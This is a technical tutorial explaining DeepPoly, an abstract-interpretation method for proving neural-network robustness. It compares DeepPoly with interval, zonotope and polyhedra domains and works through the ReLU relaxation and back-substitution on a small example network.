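# The DeepPoly abstract domain and back-substitution to the input layer

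## What is DeepPoly for, and what does a reader need to know first?

DeepPoly is a method for proving that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in a region, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer for every slightly brightened or darkened copy of one picture. Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich published it in January 2019 at POPL, a conference on the principles of programming languages, under the title *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). They gave the same name to their tool, an analyser written in Python on top of ELINA, a library for numerical program analysis. The method is still in wide use. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, count it among the most widely used certifiers for deep networks, and their own implementation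 runs it on a network with 13.6 million neurons. (Avaljot Singh leads that team; Gagandeep Singh is a co-author.)

### The task

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Two images that differ only in brightness, or in a single pixel, sometimes get different labels, and an attacker can search for such pairs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. DeepPoly is used to prove that no such example exists within a given amount of change to a given image.

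The permitted changes usually form a box. Given an image $x^0$ and a small number $\epsilon$, each pixel $i$ can take any value in $[x^0_i - \epsilon,\ x^0_i + \epsilon]$, independently of the others. The resulting set of images, $X$, is the input region. More generally, a box can have a different interval for each input, and the widths need not be equal. The rotated versions of an image do not form a box, so Singh and colleagues split the range of angles into small pieces and enclosed the rotated images from each piece in a separate box.

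Write $N(x)_k$ for the score that the network gives to class $k$ on input $x$. The network assigns class $k$ to the whole region exactly when

$$N(x)_k - N(x)_j > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in X \text{ and all } j \neq k.$$

Each of these differences is a margin. With $r$ classes there are $r-1$ margins, and a positive lower bound on every one of them, valid across all of $X$, proves that the class stays constant on $X$. It doesn't prove that $k$ is the right label, so Singh and colleagues ran their robustness tests only on images that the network already classified correctly.

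$X$ usually contains too many images to run the network on each one. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Singh and colleagues point out that if each pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$. Real pixels can take many more values. In *AI2*, the 2018 paper on an earlier analyser from the same group, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues considered a picture of the digit 8 in which only the 84 brightest pixels may change, and only by getting brighter. With 64-bit pixel values, they counted more than $10^{1154}$ images. Sampling some of these, or following the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, may turn up an adversarial example, which shows that the network gets at least one image in $X$ wrong. If the search finds none, the network may still get an untested image wrong.

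### A network as a list of assignments

DeepPoly works on a trained network as if it were a short program without loops. The first variables hold the inputs, and every further line computes one new variable from earlier ones. Four kinds of line are enough for the networks that Singh and colleagues consider:

- affine: $x_i \leftarrow v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, a weighted sum with fixed weights $w_j$ and a fixed constant $v$, the bias;
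- ReLU (rectified linear unit): $x_i \leftarrow \max(0, x_j)$, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones by 0;
- sigmoid or tanh: $x_i \leftarrow g(x_j)$, where $g$ is one of two smooth S-shaped curves;
- max-pooling: $x_i \leftarrow \max_{j \in J} x_j$, the largest value in a group $J$ of earlier variables.

Convolutional layers, the usual building block of image networks, don't need a separate kind of line in the program, because each output of a convolution is a weighted sum over a patch of inputs. A neuron in a textbook diagram becomes two lines, one for its weighted sum and one for its activation function. The program assigns each variable once, in order of index, so each line uses only variables with smaller indices than the one it assigns.

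Singh and colleagues explain their method on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs, which makes 12 variables:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_3 &\leftarrow x_1 + x_2, & x_4 &\leftarrow x_1 - x_2,\\
x_5 &\leftarrow \max(0, x_3), & x_6 &\leftarrow \max(0, x_4),\\
x_7 &\leftarrow x_5 + x_6, & x_8 &\leftarrow x_5 - x_6,\\
x_9 &\leftarrow \max(0, x_7), & x_{10} &\leftarrow \max(0, x_8),\\
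x_{11} &\leftarrow x_9 + x_{10} + 1, & x_{12} &\leftarrow x_{10}.
\end{aligned}
$$

One can think of the input as an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which can take any value in $[-1, 1]$. The scores of class 1 and class 2 are $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$. On the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the program computes $x_9 = 2$ and $x_{10} = 0$, which gives scores of 3 and 0, so the answer is class 1. The task is to show that the single margin $x_{11} - x_{12}$ is positive everywhere on the square $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$.

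In a network this small, a person can see that it is. The term $x_{10}$ occurs in both scores and cancels, which leaves a margin of $x_9 + 1$. Since $x_9$ is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so the margin is at least 1 everywhere. The difficulty is deriving such a bound mechanically, both here and in networks with thousands of neurons, which are too large for a person to work out by inspection.

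### Abstract interpretation

DeepPoly is based on abstract interpretation, a general theory that Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary computer programs. Abstract interpretation runs a program once on a description of a whole set of inputs, instead of running it many times on single inputs.

Such a description is called an abstract element. It must be finite so that a computer can store it, but it can stand for infinitely many points. For example, the pair of intervals $([0,2],[1,3])$ stands for every point of a rectangle. The concretisation function $\gamma$ maps an abstract element $a$ to the set $\gamma(a)$ of points it stands for. An abstract domain is a family of descriptions of one type, such as all lists of intervals.

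To push a description through the program, each operation $f$ needs a counterpart $f^\#$ that takes descriptions to descriptions. This counterpart is the abstract transformer of $f$ (the term is decades older than the Transformer architecture and has nothing to do with it). An abstract transformer is sound if

$$\{ f(x) \mid x \in \gamma(a) \} \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a)) \quad \text{for every abstract element } a.$$

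The new description must allow every value that $f$ can produce from the values the old one allows. It may also allow values that $f$ cannot produce, and usually does.

If each step is sound, the analysis of the whole program is sound. If the first description covers the input region $X$, the second covers everything the first operation can produce from that region, the third covers everything the first two operations can produce, and so on to the outputs. So if the margin is positive at every point the final description allows, it is positive at every output the network can produce from an input in $X$, which completes the proof.

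DeepPoly's failure to prove a property is not a counterexample to it. If the final description allows a point with a negative margin, that point may be a real output of the network or an extra point introduced by the approximation, and we cannot tell which from the description alone. Singh, Gehr and colleagues explain in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, the 2018 paper on DeepPoly's immediate predecessor DeepZ, that the property may be false, or it may be true and the abstraction too coarse to prove it. In either case, DeepPoly reports only that it could not prove the property. In a short summary of their work on AI2, Gehr and colleagues call abstract interpretation "sound, but incomplete", which is also true of DeepPoly.

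A complete solver can treat the network as a logical formula and split each ReLU into two cases, input negative or input positive, until it finds either a proof or a real counterexample. In the worst case, the number of case combinations doubles with every ReLU. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard and that solvers at the time could handle networks of up to around a hundred thousand ReLUs. Incomplete methods are faster but fail to prove some true statements, and how many they miss depends almost entirely on the choice of abstract domain.

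### Interval propagation, and what it loses

The simplest domain records one interval $[l_i, u_i]$ for each variable and nothing else. For an affine line, the smallest possible value comes from pairing each positive weight with the lower end of its variable's interval and each negative weight with the upper end:

$$l_i = v + \sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j\, l_j + \sum_{j:\, w_j < 0} w_j\, u_j,$$

and $u_i$ follows by swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$. Take $x_4 \leftarrow x_1 - x_2$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$. The lower bound is $-1 - 1 = -2$ and the upper bound is $1 - (-1) = 2$. A ReLU is even easier, since it never decreases when its input increases: one applies it to both ends. From $x_4 \in [-2,2]$ it follows that $x_6 \in [0,2]$. Both rules are sound, and both give the narrowest interval that is possible if the only thing one knows about the earlier variables is their intervals.

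Continuing this way through the example network gives the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the values the variables actually take as the inputs range over the square.

| Quantity | Interval propagation | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, $x_4$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_8$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_9$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
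| $x_{10}$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $[1, 7]$ | $[1, 5]$ |
| $x_{12}$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $[-1, 7]$ | $[1, 3]$ |

The lower bound on the margin is $-1$, so the proof fails, even though the property is true with room to spare.

The first visible loss of precision is at $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$. Both $x_5$ and $x_6$ can reach 2, but no single input makes both equal 2, because $x_5 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $x_6 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. The loss that makes the proof fail comes at the end, where the lower bound of $-1$ comes from taking $x_{10} = 0$ in the first score and $x_{10} = 2$ in the second, as if they were separate quantities.

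*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives a minimal example of the same fault. A tiny network computes $y \leftarrow -x$ and then $z \leftarrow x + y$, so its output is 0 for every input. With $x \in [0,1]$, interval propagation gives $y \in [-1,0]$ and then $z \in [-1,1]$. Each step is as tight as its input intervals allow, but the interval $[-1,0]$ doesn't record that $y$ depends on $x$, so the second step has to allow for $x = 1$ together with $y = 0$. Program analysts call a domain that doesn't track such dependencies non-relational. This loses a lot of precision on neural networks, because every neuron in a layer draws on the same earlier neurons, and so every weighted sum combines related quantities.

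### The domains available in 2018

When Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly, two well-known relational domains were on the table.

A zonotope represents each variable as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, called noise symbols, each of which ranges over $[-1,1]$. For example, the input $x \in [0,1]$ becomes $0.5 + 0.5\,\epsilon_1$. Then $-x$ is $-0.5 - 0.5\,\epsilon_1$, and adding the two gives exactly 0 because both expressions contain the same $\epsilon_1$. AI2 and DeepZ both use this domain. It keeps the linear dependence between variables that share symbols, and it handles affine operations exactly and with little computation. It has to approximate a ReLU whose input may be negative or positive. DeepZ does this by adding one new noise symbol to cover the error, which takes time proportional to the number of symbols already present. Zonotopes are also restricted in shape,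 because they are always symmetric about their centre and the region around the graph of a ReLU is not.

*Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program* (Cousot and Halbwachs, 1978) introduced general convex polyhedra to program analysis. A polyhedron may use any finite set of linear inequalities between the variables, so it can record whatever linear relations hold. But even finding the largest value of one variable means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem over all the inequalities, and the number of inequalities can grow exponentially as the analysis proceeds. Singh and colleagues judged this practically infeasible for networks with thousands of neurons.

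An example from Gehr and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They take the four points $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$ and ask for a proof that $2x_1 - x_2 \geq -2$. On the actual points the smallest value is $-1$, so the statement is true. The tightest box around them is $0 \le x_1 \le 2$, $1 \le x_2 \le 3$, which includes the spurious corner $(0,3)$, and the best bound it yields is $-3$. The proof fails. Their zonotope sets $x_1 = 1 + 0.5\,\epsilon_1 + 0.5\,\epsilon_2$ and $x_2 = 2 + 0.5\,\epsilon_1 + 0.5\,\epsilon_3$, so that

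$$2x_1 - x_2 = 0.5\,\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 - 0.5\,\epsilon_3 \geq -2,$$

and the proof just succeeds. Half of the contribution of $\epsilon_1$ has cancelled, which is the saving over the box. Their polyhedron includes the inequality $x_2 \leq 2x_1 + 1$, which is the same thing as $2x_1 - x_2 \geq -1$, the exact answer. Counting the points with whole-number coordinates that each shape lets in tells the same story: 9 for the box, 7 for the zonotope, 5 for the polyhedron, against 4 real ones.

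The most precise domain is not always the best choice, because a bound that never finishes computing proves nothing. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, observe that no single domain works best in every setting, because the network and the available computing power both matter. DeepPoly is a compromise between precision and computation. It keeps the linear inequalities of the polyhedra domain but allows each variable only one lower and one upper linear constraint, alongside an interval, so a network with $n$ variables never needs more than $2n$ of these constraints.

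## What does DeepPoly store for each neuron, and why only two linear constraints?

For each variable $x_i$, DeepPoly stores two linear expressions and two numbers. The expressions are the symbolic bounds: $a_i^{\le}$ lies below the variable's value and $a_i^{\ge}$ lies above it. Both may use only variables with smaller indices:

$$a_i^{\le}(x) = v + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j, \qquad a_i^{\ge}(x) = v' + \sum_{j<i} w'_j x_j.$$

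The two numbers stored for each neuron are its concrete bounds, $l_i$ and $u_i$. An abstract element over $n$ variables is the tuple $a = \langle a^{\le}, a^{\ge}, l, u\rangle$, which contains the constraints and bounds for every variable. Singh and colleagues (2019) also allow infinite constants, meaning no bound, but every variable stays bounded when the input region is a finite box.

These are the entries for part of the example network on the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$:

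| Variable | Symbolic lower bound | Symbolic upper bound | $l$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $1$ |
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $-2$ | $2$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $-2$ | $2$ |
| $x_5$ | $0$ | $0.5\,x_3 + 1$ | $0$ | $2$ |
| $x_6$ | $0$ | $0.5\,x_4 + 1$ | $0$ | $2$ |

An input has no earlier variables, so its symbolic bounds are constants, and these represent a box-shaped input region exactly. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, both symbolic bounds equal the weighted sum, so together they form an equation and the affine step loses no precision. Their concrete bounds come from back-substitution, which the next section explains. The entries for $x_5$ and $x_6$ come from the ReLU rule below.

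### Which points an abstract element allows

The concretisation of $a$ is the set of points that satisfy all the symbolic bounds at once:

$$\gamma_n(a) = \{\, x \in \mathbb{R}^n \mid a_i^{\le}(x) \le x_i \le a_i^{\ge}(x) \ \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, n \,\}.$$

If $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ in the example, the affine constraints force $x_3 = x_4 = 0$, but this set still contains points with $x_5$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The network computes $x_5 = 0$, so a point with $x_5 = 1$ is one that the approximation adds.

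The symbolic bounds, however, exclude points that the intervals allow. Both $x_5$ and $x_6$ have the interval $[0,2]$, but $x_5 = x_6 = 2$ would require $x_3 \ge 2$ and $x_4 \ge 2$. Adding these gives $2x_1 \ge 4$, which is impossible in the square. Interval propagation overestimated $x_7$ because it allowed this pair of values.

The definition of $\gamma_n$ doesn't include the concrete bounds. Singh and colleagues instead impose a domain invariant that all points in $\gamma_n(a)$ must lie in the box of the intervals $[l_i, u_i]$. So $l$ and $u$ follow from the symbolic bounds, and DeepPoly computes them once and stores them for later use. Some later descriptions, such as the one in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, define an element by the symbolic bounds and the interval together. As long as the invariant holds, the two definitions describe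 the same set, because adding a constraint that every point already satisfies removes no points.

### Why the bounds use only earlier variables

*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the restriction to smaller indices follows the order in which the network computes its neurons. This restriction also makes the abstract element much easier to work with than an arbitrary list of inequalities.

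One can build a point of $\gamma_n(a)$ by choosing its coordinates in order. Once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are chosen from the square, the bounds on $x_3$ are two numbers, and any value between them works. The same is true of each later coordinate up to $x_n$. With general inequalities, a seemingly valid choice of $x_1$ may leave no possible value for $x_9$, and detecting this requires solving a linear program.

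Substitution also has to end. In DeepPoly, the bounds for a variable can contain only variables with smaller indices, so each round of replacement lowers the largest index in the expression, and after finitely many rounds only a constant remains. Without this ordering, a bound for $x_5$ could contain $x_6$ while a bound for $x_6$ contained $x_5$, and substitution could continue forever.

Each abstract transformer copies the entries for $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$ unchanged and appends one entry for $x_i$. The entries for neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a computer can compute them in parallel.

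### The ReLU rule

Write $x$ for the input of a ReLU, $[l,u]$ for its concrete bounds, and $y = \max(0,x)$ for the output. The abstract transformer looks up $l$ and $u$ and distinguishes three cases:

- If $u \le 0$, the output is always 0. DeepPoly sets both symbolic bounds and both concrete bounds of $y$ to 0.
- If $l \ge 0$, the output always equals the input. Both symbolic bounds of $y$ become $x$, and $y$ takes over the interval $[l,u]$.
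- If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable, and no single linear equation describes it.

For a stable ReLU, the result is exact. In the example network, $x_7$ is the sum of two ReLU outputs and cannot be negative, so DeepPoly records $x_9 = x_7$. Because the interval is stored, choosing the case takes the same small amount of work for every ReLU, however deep in the network it is.

It also makes the result depend on how tight that interval is. As Müller, Serre and colleagues note in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), the concrete bounds determine both whether DeepPoly treats a ReLU exactly and how much error it introduces if not. Suppose $x$ really ranges over $[0,3]$ but the analysis has only established $[-1,3]$. DeepPoly then treats the ReLU as unstable and approximates it, even though the ReLU is always active and could have been handled exactly.

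For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly needs one line above the graph and one line below it. The graph runs along the horizontal axis from $(l,0)$ to the origin, then up the diagonal to $(u,u)$. The upper line joins the two ends. It has slope $u/(u-l)$ and passes through $(l,0)$, so the bound is

$$y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper bound holds for $x \le 0$ because the output is 0 and the right-hand side is nonnegative when $x \ge l$. For $x \ge 0$ the output is $x$, so the bound requires $x(u-l) \le u(x-l)$. This simplifies to $-lx \le -lu$, which is true because $-l$ is positive and $x \le u$. No linear upper bound is tighter, because any such bound must be at least 0 at $x=l$ and at least $u$ at $x=u$, and therefore lies on or above this line everywhere in between.

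Below the graph there is a choice. Both $0 \le y$ and $x \le y$ hold, since $\max(0,x)$ is at least as large as each of its arguments. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is then a lower bound too:

$$\lambda x = (1-\lambda)\cdot 0 + \lambda \cdot x \;\le\; \max(0,x) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

A slope above 1 fails at $x=u$, where $\lambda u$ exceeds $u$, and a negative slope fails at $x=l$, where $\lambda l$ is positive. A line that misses the origin never gives a tighter lower bound, because for each valid one, some valid line $\lambda x$ lies on or above it across the whole interval. The only remaining choice is therefore the value of $\lambda$.

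### Choosing the lower line by area

Singh and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that leaves the smallest area between the two lines in the $(x,y)$ plane. The vertical gap between the lines is $-\lambda l$ at the left end of the interval and $(1-\lambda)u$ at the right end. It changes linearly in between, so the area is

$$A(\lambda) = \frac{u-l}{2}\,\bigl(-\lambda l + (1-\lambda)u\bigr) = \frac{u-l}{2}\,\bigl(u - \lambda(u+l)\bigr).$$

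This is linear in $\lambda$, so an endpoint always attains the minimum and intermediate slopes need no separate check. At the endpoints the shape is a triangle, with area

$$A(0) = \frac{u(u-l)}{2}, \qquad A(1) = \frac{-l(u-l)}{2}.$$

DeepPoly therefore sets $\lambda = 0$ when $u \le -l$ and $\lambda = 1$ otherwise. The lower bound is the flat part of the ReLU if the interval reaches further into the negative numbers, and the diagonal part if it reaches further into the positive numbers.

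For $x \in [-3,1]$, the areas are 2 for $\lambda=0$ and 6 for $\lambda=1$, so DeepPoly picks $\lambda=0$ and records $0 \le y \le 0.25x + 0.75$ with the interval $[0,1]$. For $x \in [-1,3]$, the two areas swap, so DeepPoly picks $\lambda=1$ and records $x \le y \le 0.75x + 0.75$. The concrete lower bound of the output is $\lambda l$, which here is $-1$, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Setting it to 0 would break the domain invariant, because the symbolic bounds allow $y=-1$ at $x=-1$. In the running example, $x_3$ and $x_4$ both range over $[-2,2]$, so both areas are 4. DeepPoly breaks the tie by choosing $\lambda=0$, which gives the entries for $x_5$ and $x_6$ in the table.

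A smaller area does not guarantee a better proof. For the same range $x \in [-3,1]$, suppose that a later neuron computes $y - x$, whose true minimum is 0. With $\lambda=1$, the bound $y \ge x$ gives $y - x \ge 0$, which is exact. With $\lambda=0$, which has a third of the area, we only get $y - x \ge -x \ge -1$. For a lower bound on $y$ alone, $\lambda=0$ is better, since it gives 0 while $\lambda=1$ gives $-3$. The better slope depends on how the rest of the network uses $y$, and the ReLU transformer chooses $\lambda$ without that information.

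DeepPoly has no best ReLU transformer because its shapes are not closed under intersection, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. A best transformer would have to produce a shape inside both the $\lambda=0$ triangle and the $\lambda=1$ triangle. Their overlap has two lower edges, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, but DeepPoly can store only one. Any choice of $\lambda$ is therefore a heuristic. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi similarly remarks of zonotopes that once a domain offers many incomparable shapes, designing transformers becomes an art, and it is hard to predict which will do well.

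Later work has treated the rule as optional. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language for writing such analysers, and its 13-line version of DeepPoly always uses 0 as the lower bound of an unstable ReLU. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies the two fixed choices separately, as DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses α-CROWN, a verifier that adjusts each slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 by gradient descent on the final bound. The paper describes DeepPoly as the special case with no rounds of improvement. All of these variants are sound, because every $\lambda$ in $[0,1]$ gives a valid lower bound.

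### Why DeepPoly does not keep both lower bounds

The obvious alternative is to store both lower bounds, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$. Together with the upper line, they enclose the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph. The triangle's area is $-lu/2$, so for $x \in [-2,2]$ it is 2, half the area of DeepPoly's shape.

Storing the extra inequality would be cheap, since it adds only one per unstable ReLU. The trouble starts when the analysis substitutes. Consider $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$, and suppose that both ReLUs had kept both lower bounds, so that $x_5 \ge 0$, $x_5 \ge x_3$, $x_6 \ge 0$ and $x_6 \ge x_4$. To bound $x_7$ from below we replace $x_5$ and $x_6$ by lower bounds, with two options for each. That makes four constraints:

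$$x_7 \ge 0, \qquad x_7 \ge x_3, \qquad x_7 \ge x_4, \qquad x_7 \ge x_3 + x_4.$$

None of them is redundant, because each right-hand side is strictly the largest somewhere in the square. In terms of the inputs, the right-hand sides are $0$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $2x_1$, and they are strictly the largest at $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ respectively.

A negative coefficient doubles the number of upper constraints instead of lower ones. In $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$, a lower bound on $x_8$ combines one of the two lower bounds on $x_5$ with the single upper bound on $x_6$. An upper bound on $x_8$ combines the single upper bound on $x_5$ with one of the two lower bounds on $x_6$. A weighted sum of unstable ReLU outputs with $p$ positive and $n$ negative coefficients gets up to $2^p$ lower and $2^n$ upper constraints. A neuron with 100 positive weights would have up to $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$)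 lower constraints.

Depth makes this worse. Suppose each layer has two neurons, all weights are positive and all ReLUs are unstable. After one layer of ReLUs, each weighted sum has 4 lower constraints in the inputs. The next ReLU adds $y \ge 0$, making 5, so a sum of two such outputs has $5^2 = 25$. One layer later, it has $26^2 = 676$. Some of these may be redundant, but finding which takes further computation. Baader and colleagues likewise warn that keeping both lower bounds can make the number of constraints on a single neuron grow exponentially with network depth.

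Because each variable has only one lower and one upper bound, every replacement has a single option, and the expression for $x_7$ stays a single expression. DeepPoly keeps $x_7 \ge 0$ and drops the other three constraints. This loses some information. At the input $(1,0)$, the true value of $x_7$ is 2, but DeepPoly's lower line guarantees only that $x_7 \ge 0$. However, this doesn't make $l_7$ any worse, because 0 is also the true minimum of $x_7$ over the square.

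The argument against keeping both lower bounds applies only to an analysis that works by substitution. A linear program can use all the inequalities at once without multiplying them out. The monograph by Singh and colleagues describes a domain called Star Sets that keeps the full triangle for each unstable ReLU and computes concrete bounds by solving up to two linear programs per ReLU. Star Sets is more precise than DeepPoly, which uses a slightly looser shape so that it can compute bounds much faster.

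### Comparison with general polyhedra

A DeepPoly element is a polyhedron because linear inequalities define it, but it belongs to a narrow class. It has at most $2n$ inequalities, which is 24 for the example network, and each has a simple form. The bounds of an affine variable reuse the network's weights, and the bounds of a ReLU output involve at most one other variable.

In *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017) sped up Cousot and Halbwachs's general domain by two to five orders of magnitude on large programs, including Linux device drivers, without losing precision. Their method splits the variables into groups that share no constraints and handles each group separately. The worst case is still exponential, and a fully connected layer is close to it because each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, which leaves little to split.

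Earlier program analyses also restricted polyhedra, usually by limiting the form of each inequality. The Octagon domain, for example, allows at most two variables per inequality, with coefficients $1$ or $-1$. That suits ordinary programs, but not a neuron that sums hundreds of weighted inputs. According to the 2025 monograph, Octagons and similar domains are no more precise than plain intervals on affine assignments and require more computation. DeepPoly instead limits the number of inequalities per variable and lets each one contain any number of earlier variables, with any coefficients. It can therefore exactly represent weighted sums, which make up most of a network's arithmetic.

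### Comparison with zonotopes

DeepZ also handles weighted sums exactly, so the two domains differ in how they handle the ReLU. For an unstable ReLU, a zonotope that relates $x$ to $y$ with a single new noise symbol is a parallelogram with two vertical sides. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* computes the area of every sound parallelogram of this type and finds that it is smallest when the upper and lower sides have slope $u/(u-l)$. At that slope, the paper's formula gives an area of $-lu$, twice that of the exact triangle.

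DeepPoly's domain could also represent that parallelogram, because its upper side is DeepPoly's upper line and its lower side is $\lambda x$ with $\lambda = u/(u-l)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Zonotopes cannot represent DeepPoly's triangles, which lack the required symmetry. The area of DeepPoly's triangle is never larger than the parallelogram's. On $[-3,1]$ the triangle's area is 2 and the parallelogram's is 3; on $[-2,2]$ both are 4.

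Zonotopes can express some shapes that DeepPoly cannot. In two variables, a DeepPoly element bounds $x_1$ by two constants and $x_2$ by two lines in $x_1$, so it has at most four sides. The zonotope that Gehr and colleagues drew around their four points has three noise symbols and six sides, so DeepPoly cannot represent it. In general, therefore, neither domain contains the other. But the monograph reports that DeepPoly is often more precise in practice on neural networks, and *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) ranks it above zonotopes for the same task.

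A small network in the monograph shows how the choice of lower line matters. It has two inputs, $x_1 \in [0,0.6]$ and $x_2 \in [0.1,0.7]$, and a single unstable ReLU, with input $x_1 - x_2 \in [-0.7, 0.5]$ and output $y$. The margin to prove positive works out as

$$1.5 - (x_1 + x_2) + 2y.$$

DeepPoly's rule selects $\lambda = 0$, so $y \ge 0$ and the margin is at least $1.5 - 1.3 = 0.2$. This is the true minimum, which the network reaches at $x_1 = 0.6$, $x_2 = 0.7$. The lower side of the zonotope's parallelogram has slope $5/12$ and drops to about $-0.29$ at the left end of the interval. The zonotope analysis therefore includes negative values of $y$, and its lower bound on the margin is just over 0.11. Both analyses prove the property, but interval propagation does not, because it can only compare the interval bounds of the two scores.

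## How does back-substitution turn the stored constraints into numerical bounds?

The symbolic bounds of an affine neuron are expressions in the previous layer's neurons, but bounding the ReLU that follows requires two numbers, $l$ and $u$. Interval propagation computes these by substituting the previous layer's intervals immediately. DeepPoly first rewrites the expression in terms of the inputs, one layer at a time, and substitutes intervals only at the end, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel first.

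### The algorithm

To compute the lower bound $l_i$ of an affine neuron $x_i$, DeepPoly proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the neuron's affine expression, $v + \sum_j w_j x_j$.
2. Replace each variable that has a positive coefficient by its symbolic lower bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient by its symbolic upper bound.
3. Collect terms, so that each remaining variable occurs once.
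4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only input variables remain.
5. Insert the input intervals, using the lower end where the coefficient is positive and the upper end where it is negative.

The coefficient's sign matters because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. If $x_j \le 3$, then $-2x_j \ge -6$, so a lower bound on $-2x_j$ comes from an upper bound on $x_j$. Each replacement never increases the expression, so the final number is no greater than any value $x_i$ can take (a later section gives the full proof).

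Singh and colleagues write this as a recurrence. Let $b_1 = a_i^{\le}$ be the starting expression. If the current expression is $b_s(x) = v' + \sum_j w'_j x_j$, the next one is

$$b_{s+1}(x) = v' + \sum_j \Bigl( \max(0, w'_j)\, a_j^{\le}(x) + \min(w'_j, 0)\, a_j^{\ge}(x) \Bigr).$$

For each $j$, at most one of the two products is nonzero. The recurrence stops when the expression is a constant, and that constant is $l_i$. Step 5 has no separate formula because an input's symbolic bounds are already the endpoints of its interval.

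For the upper bound $u_i$, one starts from $a_i^{\ge}$ and swaps the roles of $a_j^{\le}$ and $a_j^{\ge}$. In pseudocode, the lower bound is:

```
lower_bound(e):                     # e is a linear expression
    while e contains a variable:
        new = constant term of e
        for each term w * x[j] in e:
            if w > 0:  new = new + w * symbolic_lower[j]
            else:      new = new + w * symbolic_upper[j]
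        e = new with like terms collected
    return e                        # now a single number
```

The same routine also gives upper bounds, since the upper bound of $e$ is minus the lower bound of $-e$.

### The example network in full

The previous section listed the entries up to $x_6$. The expressions for $x_3$ and $x_4$ contain only inputs, so step 5 alone gives their interval, $[-2,2]$. The calculations below start from the ReLU bounds

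$$0 \le x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1, \qquad 0 \le x_6 \le 0.5\,x_4 + 1.$$

**The neuron $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$.** Both coefficients are positive, so the lower bound uses the two lower lines and is finished after one step: $x_7 \ge 0 + 0 = 0$. The upper bound takes two substitutions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_7 &= x_5 + x_6\\
&\le (0.5\,x_3 + 1) + (0.5\,x_4 + 1) = 0.5\,x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 + 2\\
&= 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2\\
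&\le 3.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the third line, $x_2$ cancels. The interval is therefore $[0,3]$, where the stored intervals of $x_5$ and $x_6$ would have given $[0,4]$.

**The neuron $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$.** Here $x_6$ has a negative coefficient, so the lower bound on $x_8$ combines the lower line of $x_5$ with the upper line of $x_6$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_8 &\ge 0 - (0.5\,x_4 + 1) = -0.5\,x_4 - 1\\
&= -0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 1 \;\ge\; -0.5 - 0.5 - 1 = -2.
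\end{aligned}
$$

The upper bound combines the other two lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_8 &\le (0.5\,x_3 + 1) - 0 = 0.5\,x_3 + 1\\
&= 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 2.
\end{aligned}
$$

This gives $[-2,2]$, the same as interval propagation and also the true range.

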